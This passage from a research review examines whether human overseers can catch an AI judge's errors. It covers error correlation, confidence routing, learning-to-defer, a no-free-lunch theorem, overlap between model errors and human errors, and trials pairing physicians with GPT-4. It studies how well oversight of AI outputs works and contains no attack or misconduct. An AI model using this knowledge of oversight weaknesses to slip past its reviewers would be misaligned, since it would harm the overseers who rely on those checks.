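A correlation of 0.3 between the two judges' errors removes about a third of the possible gain when the AI judge is 80% accurate and more than half when it is 90% accurate. The gain disappears when the overseer, the weaker judge, is wrong on every case that the AI judge gets wrong. This happens when the correlation reaches the square root of the ratio of the overseer's odds of being right to the AI judge's, which is 0.73 for an overseer who is 75% accurate and an AI judge that is 85% accurate.

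A real routing rule sends the overseer only some of the opportunity cases, along with some of the risk cases. If those fractions are *t* and *f*, the rule gets *t*Ω − *fR* more answers right than the AI judge alone. With Ω = 60 opportunity cases and *R* = 160 risk cases, the rule improves accuracy only if *t* is more than 2.67 times *f*. Sending 70% of the opportunity cases and 20% of the risk cases gains 42 − 32 = 10 correct answers, but if the share of risk cases rises to 30%, the rule loses 6. Sending cases that both judges get right or both get wrong doesn't affect accuracy, but it takes up the overseer's time.

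### What confidence adds

The most obvious signal for choosing between the judges is how confident each one is. Suppose the AI judge is confident about 700 of the 1,000 sentences and right on 651 of them, and unsure about the other 300 and right on 199. The overseer is right on 75% of each group. Sending the unsure group to the overseer produces 651 + 225 = 876 correct answers, compared with 850 for the AI judge alone. This happens if the unsure group contains 50 of the 60 opportunity cases in the original table and only 24 of the 160 risk cases.

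This requires *discrimination*, meaning that the AI judge is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. *Calibration* alone is not enough. An AI judge that reported 85% confidence on every sentence would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would not help decide which sentences to hand over. If it instead reported 99% for the first group and 90% for the second, it would be badly overconfident, but a cutoff at 95% would separate the groups perfectly.

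Calibration is also easier to repair than discrimination. A developer can learn from past cases that "90%" from this judge means 66%, and relabel it. Relabelling that keeps the order of the scores leaves discrimination unchanged. Calibration still matters for comparing judges, because an overseer's "fairly sure" and an AI judge's "90%" must be on the same scale before anyone can tell which is higher.

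In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) calculate how much discrimination helps. They measure discrimination as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is no better than chance. In the simplest version of their model, the person has the same chance of being right on every case. The best rule is then to follow the AI only when its confidence is above the *switch point*, the level at which the AI and the person are equally likely to be right.

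Under this rule, a less accurate AI can be the better partner. For a person who is right 75% of the time, Li and Steyvers's formula gives a combined accuracy of about 87% with an AI that has 80% accuracy and 85% discrimination. With an AI that has 85% accuracy but only 60% discrimination, the combined accuracy is just 85.1%, because the AI's confidence rarely helps identify cases the person should decide instead. They also tested the idea on 110 people who judged which colour of dot was most common in a short animation. An AI with better discrimination improved people's decisions, and in some conditions a less accurate AI helped more than a more accurate one.

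In this model, the overseer is equally accurate whether the AI is unsure or confident, but the cases an AI is unsure about may be hard for people too. If the overseer in the example got only 65% of the 300 sentences the AI was unsure about right, handing them over would yield 195 correct answers instead of the AI judge's 199.

Real confidence scores are also less informative than those in these examples. On safety-related tasks, Shi and colleagues measured discrimination of 73% for Sonnet's stated confidence, 68% for Gemini's, and 64% for the level of agreement within human committees. Adjusting the scores improved their calibration but not necessarily their discrimination, and using them for routing brought little benefit.

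Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, express the hurdle in terms of disagreements. In the running example, the AI judge is right in 160 of 220 disagreements, or 73%, so a rule for choosing between the two judges must be right more often than that to improve on the AI alone. Guo, Wu and Yiu argue that no rule based on confidence can do this above some level of error correlation, because most of the remaining disagreements are cases on which both judges are unsure. Their simple formula for that level holds only for judges close to 50% accurate, so it is not suitable for screening more capable pairs.

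Confidence also matters when the judges agree. Suppose one judge gives an answer a 70% probability and the other gives it 97%. If their evidence is independent and both answers were equally likely beforehand, multiplying their odds gives about 75 to 1, or 98.7%. If both judges read the same web page, multiplying would count that page's evidence twice. Wood and colleagues use these numbers to illustrate averaging the logarithms of the odds instead, which gives about 90%.

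### Accuracy gap against correlation

Steyvers and colleagues combined these elements in one model and tested it on images. They distorted 1,200 photographs with four levels of noise and had 145 people sort them into 16 categories. Five image classifiers (AlexNet, DenseNet161, GoogleNet, ResNet152 and VGG-19) did the same task after varying amounts of training on noisy images. All five are old now, but the relationships in the model do not depend on these particular classifiers.

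In the model, each judge has a strength: how far the true label stands out from the others in that judge's internal scores, relative to the noise. If the strengths are *a* and *b* and the noise has correlation ρ, the pair's combined strength is

√((*a*² + *b*² − 2ρ*ab*) / (1 − ρ²))

The combined strength falls as the correlation ρ rises, until ρ equals the ratio of the weaker judge's strength to the stronger judge's. At that ratio, the combined strength equals the stronger judge's own, so the weaker judge adds nothing. The same condition applies when averaging numerical estimates.

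Steyvers and colleagues compared mixed pairs with pairs of people and pairs of classifiers, not with the better single judge. The estimated correlation was around 0.4 between people and classifiers, against about 0.7 for two people or two classifiers. Even with this lower correlation, mixed pairs did better than the other pairs only when the difference in accuracy between the person and the classifier fell within a fairly narrow range. A person paired with AlexNet, the weakest classifier, did not always beat two people. Reducing the correlation further would widen the range, but the model predicts that it would still have limits at zero correlation. Within the range, a classifier less accurate than a person could help that person more than a second person would.

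Their results also show how much of the gain comes from information beyond the labels. On the noisiest images, combining labels alone gave 63.6% accuracy. Adding people's confidence raised this to 68.6%, adding the classifiers' confidence instead raised it to 70.7%, and adding both raised it to 72.2%. Allowing for each side's tendency to confuse particular categories brought it to 74.8%. The classifiers' scores may have helped more because they covered all 16 categories, while people gave only a single rating.

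### Learning when to defer

Routing cases by the AI judge's confidence ignores what the overseer is good at. *Learning to defer* methods train a model both to answer cases and to decide which ones to leave to a person. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) prove in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that the most accurate rule is to defer whenever the person is at least as likely to be right on that case as the model's best answer. Because the comparison is case by case, a person who is weaker overall can still take the cases where they have an advantage.

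Neither probability is known in advance, so the model has to learn from past cases that record the right answer and the person's answer. Mozannar and Sontag add "defer" to the model's list of possible answers and train it to minimise

−log(probability of the right answer) − *e* × log(probability of "defer")

where *e* is 1 if the person was right and 0 otherwise. When the person was wrong, the model is rewarded only for finding the right answer itself. When the person was right, it is rewarded for the right answer and for deferring. With enough data and a flexible enough model, this training leads to the best rule.

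A simpler approach is to train the model alone, estimate separately how reliable the person is, and compare the two. Mozannar and Sontag give an example where this fails. The cases fall into two groups, and the person judges the larger group perfectly, partly by using information the model lacks. The model can only separate the two answers with a straight line. If it is trained alone on all the cases, that line fits neither group well. Training it together with the deferral rule lets it leave the larger group to the person and fit the smaller one well. A model that would score worse on its own may therefore work better with the person.

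*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) is part of later work that has extended the method to several experts, missing human answers and experts who change over time. A remaining weakness, which Shi and colleagues note, is that the standard methods treat the person's ability as fixed. Ability changes with experience and assistance, so a rule learned from unaided reviewers may be inaccurate for the same reviewers once they have an AI tool.

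### No free lunch

Without records of the judges' past answers, no fixed rule for combining their probabilities into a yes-or-no verdict works for every pair of well-calibrated judges. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove this in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*. Their proof covers all such rules, including averaging, majority voting and following the more confident judge. Unless a rule essentially always follows the same judge, it will do worse than the least accurate judge for some sets of judges.

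Their proof builds cases that defeat any given rule. Here is an example in the same style, with 90 plans of three kinds:

| Plans | Truth | Overseer's probability of "unsafe" | AI judge's probability of "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Safe | 75% | 33% |
| 60 | Unsafe | 75% | 100% |
| 10 | Unsafe | 100% | 33% |

Combining two calibrated judges can produce more errors than either makes alone. Suppose an overseer and an AI judge each estimate the probability that each of 90 plans is unsafe, and flag those above 50%. The overseer rates 80 plans at 75%, of which 60 are unsafe, and the AI judge rates 30 at 33%, of which 10 are unsafe. Each correctly rates its remaining plans at 100%. The overseer therefore makes 20 errors and the AI judge 10. Following the more confident judge on each plan flags all 90, because 75% is further from 50% than 33% is, and so makes 20 errors. If another 90 plans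 are added with the judges' roles swapped, each judge makes 30 errors in total, but following the more confident one makes 40. Averaging their probabilities also makes 40.

The overseer's 75% rating is accurate across all the plans that receive it, but not across the subset that the AI judge rates at 33%, all of which are safe. Calibration describes each judge separately, but combining their ratings well requires knowing how often each is right given what the other has said. Someone with records of both judges' past ratings could see that a 75% paired with a 33% always means "safe", and would make no errors. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) reports a related result, that even an ideal combined prediction is not, in general, calibrated to everything the person knows.

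The theorem allows one exception. A calibrated judge is always right when reporting 0% or 100%, and can then safely overrule the other judge. Peng and colleagues suggest letting one judge decide and having the other step in only to correct obvious mistakes. The guarantee requires complete certainty, so even a calibrated 95% is not enough. People and AI systems that say they are certain are sometimes wrong, so in practice this arrangement is sensible but not guaranteed.

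The theorem is about guarantees, so a rule without one can still work well on a particular task. It also applies only to accuracy on yes-or-no decisions. If the goal is a probability with a small squared error, the ambiguity decomposition implies that averaging the two judges' probabilities never does worse than the less accurate judge. For yes-or-no decisions, Peng and colleagues identify two ways to do better. One is for the judges' errors to be independent, which nobody can ensure between a person and an AI. The other is to learn from data on how the two judges behave together.

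Such learning needs a lot of data because only disagreements are informative. The confidence rule in the running example changed 74 verdicts per 1,000 sentences, 50 for the better and 24 for the worse. With 1,000 labelled sentences, the net gain of 26 is about three times its standard error, so a developer could be fairly sure it was real. With 100, the expected net gain is only 2.6, with a standard error of 2.7, so about one test in five would show no gain or a loss.

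## Do people and AI systems err on different cases?

Measuring how often an overseer could correct an AI judge requires having people and models judge the same items separately. Studies that do this find that AI models' errors resemble each other's more than they resemble people's. But some of the apparent difference comes from random human slips, which don't help an overseer correct the AI.

### Models share errors across companies

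The nine models on Kohli's panel came from seven families, yet their errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.39, making the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. The panel's majority vote beat its best member, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, by only 0.2 points. On two similar datasets, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

Models from different companies were only slightly less correlated than models from the same company, with an average correlation of 0.39 against about 0.44. The three most correlated pairs all came from different companies, led by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering raised the average correlation to 0.46.

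Human disagreement about the items does not explain most of the overlap in the models' errors. Kohli sorted the items into three groups by how much 100 human annotators had disagreed about them, then shuffled each model's errors within each group. If human disagreement explained the overlap, the correlation between the models' errors would have survived the shuffling, but it fell to 0.06. Three groups are coarse, but even with ten, at least two-thirds of the panel's shortfall against independent judges remained unexplained.

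*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covers many more models and instead measures how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses among the three wrong options. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guesses.

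Models from the same company, with the same underlying architecture or of similar size agreed on more wrong answers. More accurate models also did so, even when they shared none of these traits. On the first leaderboard, Kim and colleagues' regression predicts an agreement rate of 60% for two models of average accuracy and 74% for two that are each one standard deviation above average. A developer who picks the two best models available may therefore get two that share many mistakes.

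Random guessing is a lenient baseline for how often models should agree on wrong answers, because some wrong options tempt everybody. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) uses a stricter baseline that accounts for each model's own preferences among the wrong options. On a small set of difficult science questions, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 and gave the same wrong answer to 10 of those (71%), while the baseline predicted 38%. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same wrong answer to 6 of the 12 questions they both missed, which could be chance.

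None of these percentages measures how often two models are wrong on the same case. On a true-or-false question, two judges who are both wrong always give the same answer, so *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) divides the number of documents that both models misclassified by the number that at least one misclassified. This share averaged 52% on one classification task, compared with the roughly 13% expected if the models' errors were unrelated.

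### How independent are people?

Kohli's comparison suggests that people judge much more independently of one another than models do. On the three datasets, the human panels were worth 5.8, 4.8 and 4.0 effective votes, compared with 2.2, 2.4 and 2.5 for the nine models.

Kohli simulated these human panels by drawing ten labels at random for each item from the pool that the 100 annotators had produced, treating the annotators as interchangeable. Each simulated panelist therefore combines many people's answers. Under the effective-votes formula, 5.8 effective votes from ten panelists implies an error correlation of only about 0.08.

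The answer key also overstates human accuracy, because it was the majority view of the same 100 annotators. If 90 of them misread a sentence in the same way, the key counted their misreading as correct and marked the ten careful readers wrong, along with any model that had read the sentence properly. Errors shared by most annotators therefore don't show up in such data, and correct answers shared by several models can be counted as shared errors.

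The finding about models does not depend on this key. Kohli also gave the nine models 1,000 items from RewardBench, a test of choosing the better of two answers, which has its own fixed key. Together, the models were worth 1.99 effective votes. The human figures are much less certain. They also describe only how people's errors overlap with other people's, so they don't show how far people's errors overlap with a model's.

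### People and models looking for fake photographs

In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) directly measured the overlap between human and AI errors. They collected 200 real photographs of the kind people submit in consumer and insurance disputes, such as damaged goods and receipts, and made 1,200 fake counterparts with six image generators. Each of 136 people without forensic training judged ten real and ten fake images. Four models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL-235B) judged all 1,400.

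People were right 64.8% of the time and erred about equally often on real and fake images. The models never called a real photograph fake, but on average they caught only 44% of the fakes. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.66 to 0.84, compared with only 0.26 to 0.34 between people's errors and any one model's.

All four models missed the same 38.8% of the fakes. Tan and colleagues compare this with the 9.9% that four independent detectors with the same average catch rate would all miss. That figure assumes that every fake is equally hard to spot, but the models caught 98% of the fakes from one generator, Qwen-Image-Plus, and 6% of those from another, Gemini-3-Pro-Image. Given each model's catch rate for each generator, all four would miss about 29% of the fakes if their errors were otherwise independent. Most of the excess therefore comes from generators whose fakes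 are hard for all four models to spot, so a test with other generators could give a very different overlap.

Some of the difference between people's and models' judgments seems to come from a difference in knowledge. One fake image showed burnt toast next to freshly diced tomatoes. All four models judged it real with high confidence, but one participant rejected it, reasoning that nobody would plate burnt food with fresh tomatoes. But the models accepted every real receipt, while people called 51% of them fake, often because of creases and warped paper.

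Tan and colleagues report that people were right and most of the models wrong on 18.8% of images, while the models were right and most people wrong on 10.4%. Both groups were wrong on another 15.2%. If each group is treated as a single judge, a perfect rule for choosing between them could have gained at most 10.4 percentage points over people, the more accurate group. Tan and colleagues recommend combining people and models, but they measured only the overlap and did not test a combined verdict.

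The balance between opportunity and risk also depends on how many images are fake. In this collection, six out of seven were. If only one in ten were fake and the error rates stayed the same, the average model would be wrong on 5.6% of all images, which is the most that people could correct. But on about 32% of all images, people would reject a real photograph that the model had accepted.

### Random slips can pass for different knowledge

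People sometimes misread a question, press the wrong button or guess. Such slips reduce the correlation between their errors and a model's, which makes the two look complementary even if the person knows nothing that the model doesn't.

Suppose an overseer and an AI judge are each right on 800 of 1,000 true-or-false questions, with an error correlation of 0.5. The overseer then becomes careless and reverses a random fifth of their verdicts:

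| | Careful overseer | Careless overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer right | 800 | 680 |
| Error correlation with AI judge | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Only overseer right (opportunity) | 80 | 88 |
| Only AI judge right (risk) | 80 | 208 |
| Oracle choice | 880 | 888 |

The error correlation halves, and both the opportunity and the score for oracle choice rise, although the overseer has only become worse. This happens because a random reversal sometimes turns a wrong verdict into a right one. These accidental corrections raise the score for oracle choice, but a real rule cannot distinguish them from correct verdicts based on knowledge.

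The fake photographs show the same problem. People caught 48.5% of the fakes from Gemini-3-Pro-Image, while the models caught 6%. But people also called 35.8% of the real photographs fake. Someone who flagged 36% of all images at random would catch about 36% of these fakes, so only the remaining 13 points or so are evidence that people could tell fake photographs from real ones. The study can't show which catches were lucky guesses, because it collected barely more than one usable human judgment per fake.

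Several ratings of each item can separate the two explanations. Suppose a single overseer corrects 40% of an AI judge's errors. Perhaps all overseers know the answer to the same 40% of those cases and get the rest wrong. Or perhaps each overseer has a 40% chance of being right on every one of them. With one rating per case, the two situations look identical. A majority vote among several overseers tells them apart:

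| Overseers per case | AI errors corrected, if all know the same 40% | AI errors corrected, if each has a 40% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 40% | 35% |
| 5 | 40% | 32% |
| Unlimited | 40% | 0% |

Repeated ratings also allow a correction to the human–model correlation. If the model's answers are stable, dividing this correlation by the square root of the human–human correlation estimates how strongly the model's errors correlate with the errors people share. For example, if two people's errors correlate at only 0.36, a seemingly low human–model correlation of 0.30 becomes 0.30 / √0.36 = 0.50.

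A simpler check is whether people's errors correlate more with each other's than with the model's. If slips alone explained a low human–model correlation, the correlation between two people would be even lower, since both of them slip. For the noisy photographs in Steyvers and colleagues' study, the correlation was about 0.7 between two people and about 0.4 between a person and a classifier, so different images were hard for people and for classifiers.

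Other data are less encouraging. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets in which people had judged cases without AI help, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When one person was right and the AI wrong, a second unaided person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time, close to the 50% expected from a coin toss. When the AI was right and the first person wrong, the second person sided with the AI 71% of the time.

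Many of the first person's corrections were therefore either lucky or based on knowledge that the second person lacked. Researchers would have to ask the same person again to tell which, since someone who knows the answer should usually repeat it. A developer can't rely on luck, but if some people reliably catch particular errors, the developer could send them cases where those errors are likely.

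### Physicians and language models

Medical diagnosis provides stronger evidence that people can supply answers that models miss. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) used 2,133 written patient cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform for medical professionals. Physicians had submitted 40,762 responses, about 19 per case. Five models diagnosed the same cases: Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro 1.0, Llama 2 70B, Mistral Large and GPT-4. Much stronger models have since overtaken all five. The physicians never saw the models' answers.

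Each model listed its five most likely diagnoses in order, while physicians could give one or several. Zöller and colleagues matched different names for the same condition, then pooled the lists. A diagnosis earned one point for first place, half a point for second, a third of a point for third, and so on. They multiplied these points by a weight based on the past accuracy of the model, or of physicians as a group, and ranked the diagnoses by their totals. They learned the weights on one-fifth of the cases and tested the pooled lists on the rest.

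Four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician. Even so, combining any of the models with one physician's list gave more accurate results than either alone. The strongest model gained the least and the weakest gained the most. Adding more physicians improved accuracy further. Adding one of the two best models to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician, so the benefit did not come only from having more opinions.

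The models left the right diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. A single physician named it in 30% to 38% of those cases, and five physicians pooled together named it in 55% to 65%. Pooling would not have helped this much if the single physicians had mostly been lucky. A pooled list may contain more diagnoses than one physician's, which could explain part of the increase. But five physicians together also put the right diagnosis first more often, in 27% to 36% of the cases a model had missed, compared with 20% to 26% for one physician.

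For the model that missed the fewest diagnoses, the published percentages imply an error correlation of about 0.31 with one physician and 0.39 with five physicians pooled. The five corrected nearly twice as many of the model's errors as one physician did, even though their own errors were more like the model's. Pooling had removed some of the physicians' individual errors, and those errors had lowered the correlation without helping the patient.

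Diagnosis is well suited to pooling human and AI judgments because there are tens of thousands of possible answers. When a physician and a model were both wrong, they seldom listed the same wrong condition first, and they did so less often than two wrong models did. A match between a physician and a model is therefore strong evidence that the diagnosis is right. An overseer who can only approve or reject a plan doesn't have this advantage, since any two wrong verdicts on the same plan match. Zöller and colleagues caution that the platform's editors may have chosen cases for their teaching value, and that the gains are probably an upper bound on what clinics could expect.

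### Mistakes that people and models have in common

On some everyday reasoning tasks, people and models make the same mistakes. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 433 short questions to 142 people and 46 language models. In one, some soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the reader is asked whether the soup gets warmer or colder. It gets colder, because it isn't on the stove, but people and models both tended to choose "warmer". Irrelevant details had large effects. For example, 79% of people answered correctly when the question was about coffee, but fewer than 1% did when it was about stew.

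Studdiford and Lupyan divided a set of questions, 71% of which people answered correctly, into 22 groups by topic and format. How hard each group was for people had a correlation of 0.89 with how hard it was for Google's Gemma-4-12B, the model whose results fitted people's best. This can't be compared directly with the correlations of about 0.3 for photographs and diagnoses, because averaging over groups removes random slips and hides differences between individual questions. Within the groups, the match between people and the model was only moderate.

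These human errors were partly systematic. Studdiford and Lupyan showed a second set of participants some questions twice. Those who had answered a question wrongly had nearly four times the odds of getting it wrong again, and many defended their wrong answers in writing. Adding more overseers of the same kind would not remove such errors, and an AI judge with the same habits would agree with the wrong answers.

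People and AI systems may make similar kinds of errors but on different cases. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) finds that language models' mistakes fall into much the same categories as people's, although the order in which problems appear affects models less. Two judges could each make half their errors by overlooking a detail and still overlook different details. Measuring how many errors one could correct for the other requires comparing their answers item by item.

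The strongest models in Studdiford and Lupyan's study resembled people less because they avoided many of the mistakes that people made. DeepSeek-R1 answered 90% of questions correctly, and GPT-5.2 answered 87% correctly. This kind of difference makes relying on the person riskier without giving the person more chances to correct the model. An average participant could have corrected GPT-5.2 on at most 13% of the questions, and GPT-5.2 could have corrected the participant on at least 16%.

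## Do people who see an AI's answer beat the better of the two?

An overseer could in principle correct some of an AI judge's errors, and the usual approach is to show the overseer the AI's answer. In experiments, people who see the AI's answer do better on average than people working alone. But when the AI is the stronger judge, they tend to do worse than the AI alone.

### What 106 experiments found

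The broadest evidence comes from a 2024 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) by Vaccaro and colleagues. They searched three databases for experiments from January 2020 to June 2023, found 5,126 papers and kept 74. To qualify, a paper had to report the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI. It also had to give the number of participants and the spread of their scores, or enough detail to calculate them. The 74 papers covered 106 experiments, which supplied 370 comparisons (*effect sizes*) because many had several conditions or measures.

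Because the experiments scored performance in different units, the team converted the results to a common scale called *Hedges' g*:

g = (pair's average score − baseline's average score) / standard deviation of scores

The full formula also corrects for small samples. If participants' accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of −0.23 means the pair scored 2.3 points below the baseline. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

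The same g can correspond to different changes in the number of errors. A gain of 5 points is a g of 0.5 if the standard deviation of participants' scores is 10 points, but 0.25 if it is 20. Luck spreads scores more widely when each person judges 15 cases than when each judges 500, and the meta-analysis includes experiments of both sizes.

The result depends heavily on the baseline:

| Pair compared with | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
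|---|---|---|
| Better single judge | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| AI alone | +0.30 | −0.03 to 0.62 |

Pairs can do better on average than people alone and better on average than AI alone, yet still do worse than the better of the two in each experiment. Suppose people score 60 in one experiment, the AI scores 80 and the pair scores 76. In a second experiment, people score 80, the AI scores 60 and the pair scores 76 again. People and the AI each average 70, so the pair's average is 6 points higher than either, but in both experiments the pair scores 4 points below the better of the two.

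In an early draft of the paper, the team used the term "weak synergy" when people with AI did better than people alone. One reviewer objected that people also do better with Google or Word, according to the reviewer exchange that Nature Human Behaviour published as *Peer Review Information*. The team changed the term to "augmentation".

### When pairs gained and when they lost

The clearest predictor of synergy was which judge was better alone:

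| Better alone | Comparisons | g against people alone | g against better single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 249 | +0.74 | −0.54 |
| People | 121 | +0.40 | +0.46 |

When people are the better judges, the last two columns show the same comparison. Their values differ slightly only because they come from separate statistical models.

Seeing the AI's answer therefore helped people in both groups. It helped them more when the AI was stronger, but not enough to match the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. That may be true, but the pattern could arise without it, because a person who is already better than the AI achieves synergy with any net improvement, while a weaker person must first close the gap.

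The type of task also mattered. When people chose between options or gave a number, the average g against the better single judge was −0.27. When they created something open-ended, such as text or an image, it was +0.19. The difference between these two kinds of task was statistically significant, but the gain on creative tasks was not, because there were only 34 comparisons. The average was lowest for yes-or-no decisions, at −0.53. This is discouraging for oversight because checking an AI's output often ends in a yes or a no. Other differences between the experiments may account for part of the loss.

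Two popular ways of improving advice, explaining the AI's answer and showing its confidence, made little difference. The average was −0.25 with an explanation and −0.21 without one. It was −0.12 when people saw the AI's confidence and −0.29 when they did not, a difference that could be due to chance. The averages come from different experiments, so a particular kind of explanation could still help on a particular task.

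### How far the average can be trusted

The average loss is a poor guide to how any particular pair will do, because the effects varied widely. The estimated standard deviation of the true effects was about 1.1, nearly five times the size of the average loss. If the effects followed a bell curve, about 42% of them would favour the pair over the better single judge. The actual share was similar, with the pair doing better in 140 (44%) of 315 comparisons on decision tasks scored by accuracy. The average itself is fairly stable, since leaving out any one effect, experiment or paper kept it between −0.28 and −0.19.

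The choice of baseline could also bias the result. Vaccaro and colleagues used whichever of the two solo scores was higher, and a score can be high by luck. Suppose people and an AI are equally good, and an experiment estimates the people's score from 50 participants. Picking the higher score would set the baseline about 0.06 standard deviations too high on average, so a pair that was as good as either would appear to have a g of −0.06. This is only about a quarter of the reported loss, and the bias shrinks when one judge is clearly better. The bias also makes pairs look worse than they are, so it cannot explain why pairs gained in experiments where people scored higher than the AI.

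The choice of cases also introduces luck. An AI may happen to do well on the 30 cases in an experiment, but assisted participants see the same good answers, so some of this luck cancels out.

Statistical tests suggested that researchers were more likely to publish results showing a gain over people alone (augmentation), so the true gain may be smaller than 0.64. The same tests found no sign of publication bias for synergy.

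#### Old systems

The search ended only seven months after the release of ChatGPT, and most of the AI systems were far weaker than today's. In 65 comparisons, the researchers made up the AI's answers themselves. The average effect relative to the better single judge rose from −0.56 for papers published in 2020 to +0.11 for those published in 2023. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may have become better at designing experiments to produce synergy.

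Extending that trend to current models would be risky. As AI overtakes people on more tasks, more pairs will resemble the group in which the AI alone did better than the person alone, where the average was −0.54. One of the journal's reviewers similarly predicted that pairs would rarely beat the better judge on average performance as the technology improved.

The same reviewer thought average performance was the wrong test for high-stakes work, where people stay involved mainly to catch rare but severe errors. In response, the team added a passage recommending measures that account for the harm different errors cause. Their pooled results still use the scores from the original experiments, so they can't show how often people prevented the worst errors.

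#### Mostly advice

Because nearly all of the systems used assistance, the average loss says little about routing or about combining separate verdicts.

Only three experiments divided the work between the person and the AI in advance. Their four comparisons had an average g of +0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87. In one experiment, Hemmer and colleagues trained an image classifier to predict how well people would do on each image, keep only the images where its own predicted performance was better, and leave the rest to people. Together they were right 84% of the time, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. In another, physical therapists corrected the information the AI used to assess patients, which raised accuracy to 93%, from 75% for the therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone. In the third, people edited AI-written summaries, which then scored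 5.5 out of 7, below the 5.8 for summaries people wrote alone.

### Would people do better with practice?

People may need practice to learn when to trust an AI. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, first posted in December 2025, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue that the experiments in the meta-analysis rarely gave participants that practice. They reviewed all 74 papers and recorded features such as the number of cases, practice rounds, payment for good performance, and whether participants were told the right answer after each case.

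The typical experiment had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on the right answers. Only 10 of the 74 papers included feedback, and they supplied 98 of the 370 comparisons. The average effect size (g), measured against the better of the human or the AI alone, was +0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it. The estimated difference was 0.34, but its 95% interval ran from −0.01 to 0.69, so the evidence that feedback makes a difference is weak.

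The contrast was sharper when the AI explained its answers. The average was +0.30 when people got both explanations and feedback, and −0.31 when they got explanations alone. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can check whether the AI's reasoning led to the right answer. But the positive average comes from only 24 comparisons in four papers, and its interval includes zero.

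These results cannot show that feedback caused the improvement, because none of the studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not. Researchers who provide feedback may also choose different tasks, or an AI closer to people's own accuracy. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis, accounting for the original meta-analysis's moderators one at a time, and feedback remained associated with better results. That makes some alternative explanations less likely, but it can't rule out several differences acting together or differences that nobody recorded.

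Learning can also help people do better than they would alone without helping them beat the better of human and AI. In three datasets that recorded performance case by case, participants gradually learned to follow a better-performing AI when they had useful signals to guide them. Following the AI can, by itself, only bring them up to its level. Feedback also requires known answers, which an overseer may not have when checking new AI output.

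### Physicians with GPT-4

A well-known randomised trial shows that a strong AI can add little when people are simply given access to it. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) recruited 50 physicians in late 2023 for *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. Half could use GPT-4 through ChatGPT Plus along with their usual resources, such as Google and medical reference sites, and the other half had only those usual resources. Each physician had an hour to work through up to six written cases, drawn from real patients and never publicly released.

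For each case, the physicians named three possible diagnoses, listed findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Graders who didn't know which group an answer came from awarded points for each part. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 points, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8, so the trial did not establish even that GPT-4 improved the physicians' scores.

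The researchers also gave the cases to GPT-4 on its own, three times each. Its median score was 92%. They estimated that it outscored the physicians without GPT-4 by 16 points, though the interval was wide, from 2 to 30.

GPT-4's 92% was a score that rewarded complete written reasoning, not the share of patients it diagnosed correctly. A physician who found the right diagnosis but listed few supporting findings lost points. A model that writes long, thorough answers has an advantage on such a test, especially against people with a time limit.

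The physicians may also have received worse answers from GPT-4 than the researchers did. The researchers had refined their instructions to the model over several rounds, while the physicians had no training and could use it however they liked. The trial therefore can't show whether the physicians failed to get good answers from GPT-4 or got them and didn't use them. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review from October 2026, notes that the trial did not identify overconfidence as the cause either.

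### Later trials

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up trial, made it easier for physicians to get a full answer. It used the same six cases and scoring method with 70 physicians and a customised GPT-4. The physicians pasted in each case, and the model produced its own analysis. It could also compare this with the physician's analysis and point out where they disagreed.

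Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. Those who answered first and then revised their answers scored 82%, up from 75% before they saw the analysis. The AI alone scored 87% according to the paper's results section and 90% according to its abstract, and the difference between its score and the assisted physicians' scores was not statistically significant. The AI clearly helped the physicians, but they did not score higher with its help than the AI did alone. Better access to the model's answers probably explains some of the improvement over the first trial, although the model's instructions and the participants had also changed.

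Another trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, gave 92 physicians five cases requiring decisions about treatment and further tests. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it but took about two minutes longer per case. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), the physicians with GPT-4 did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone.

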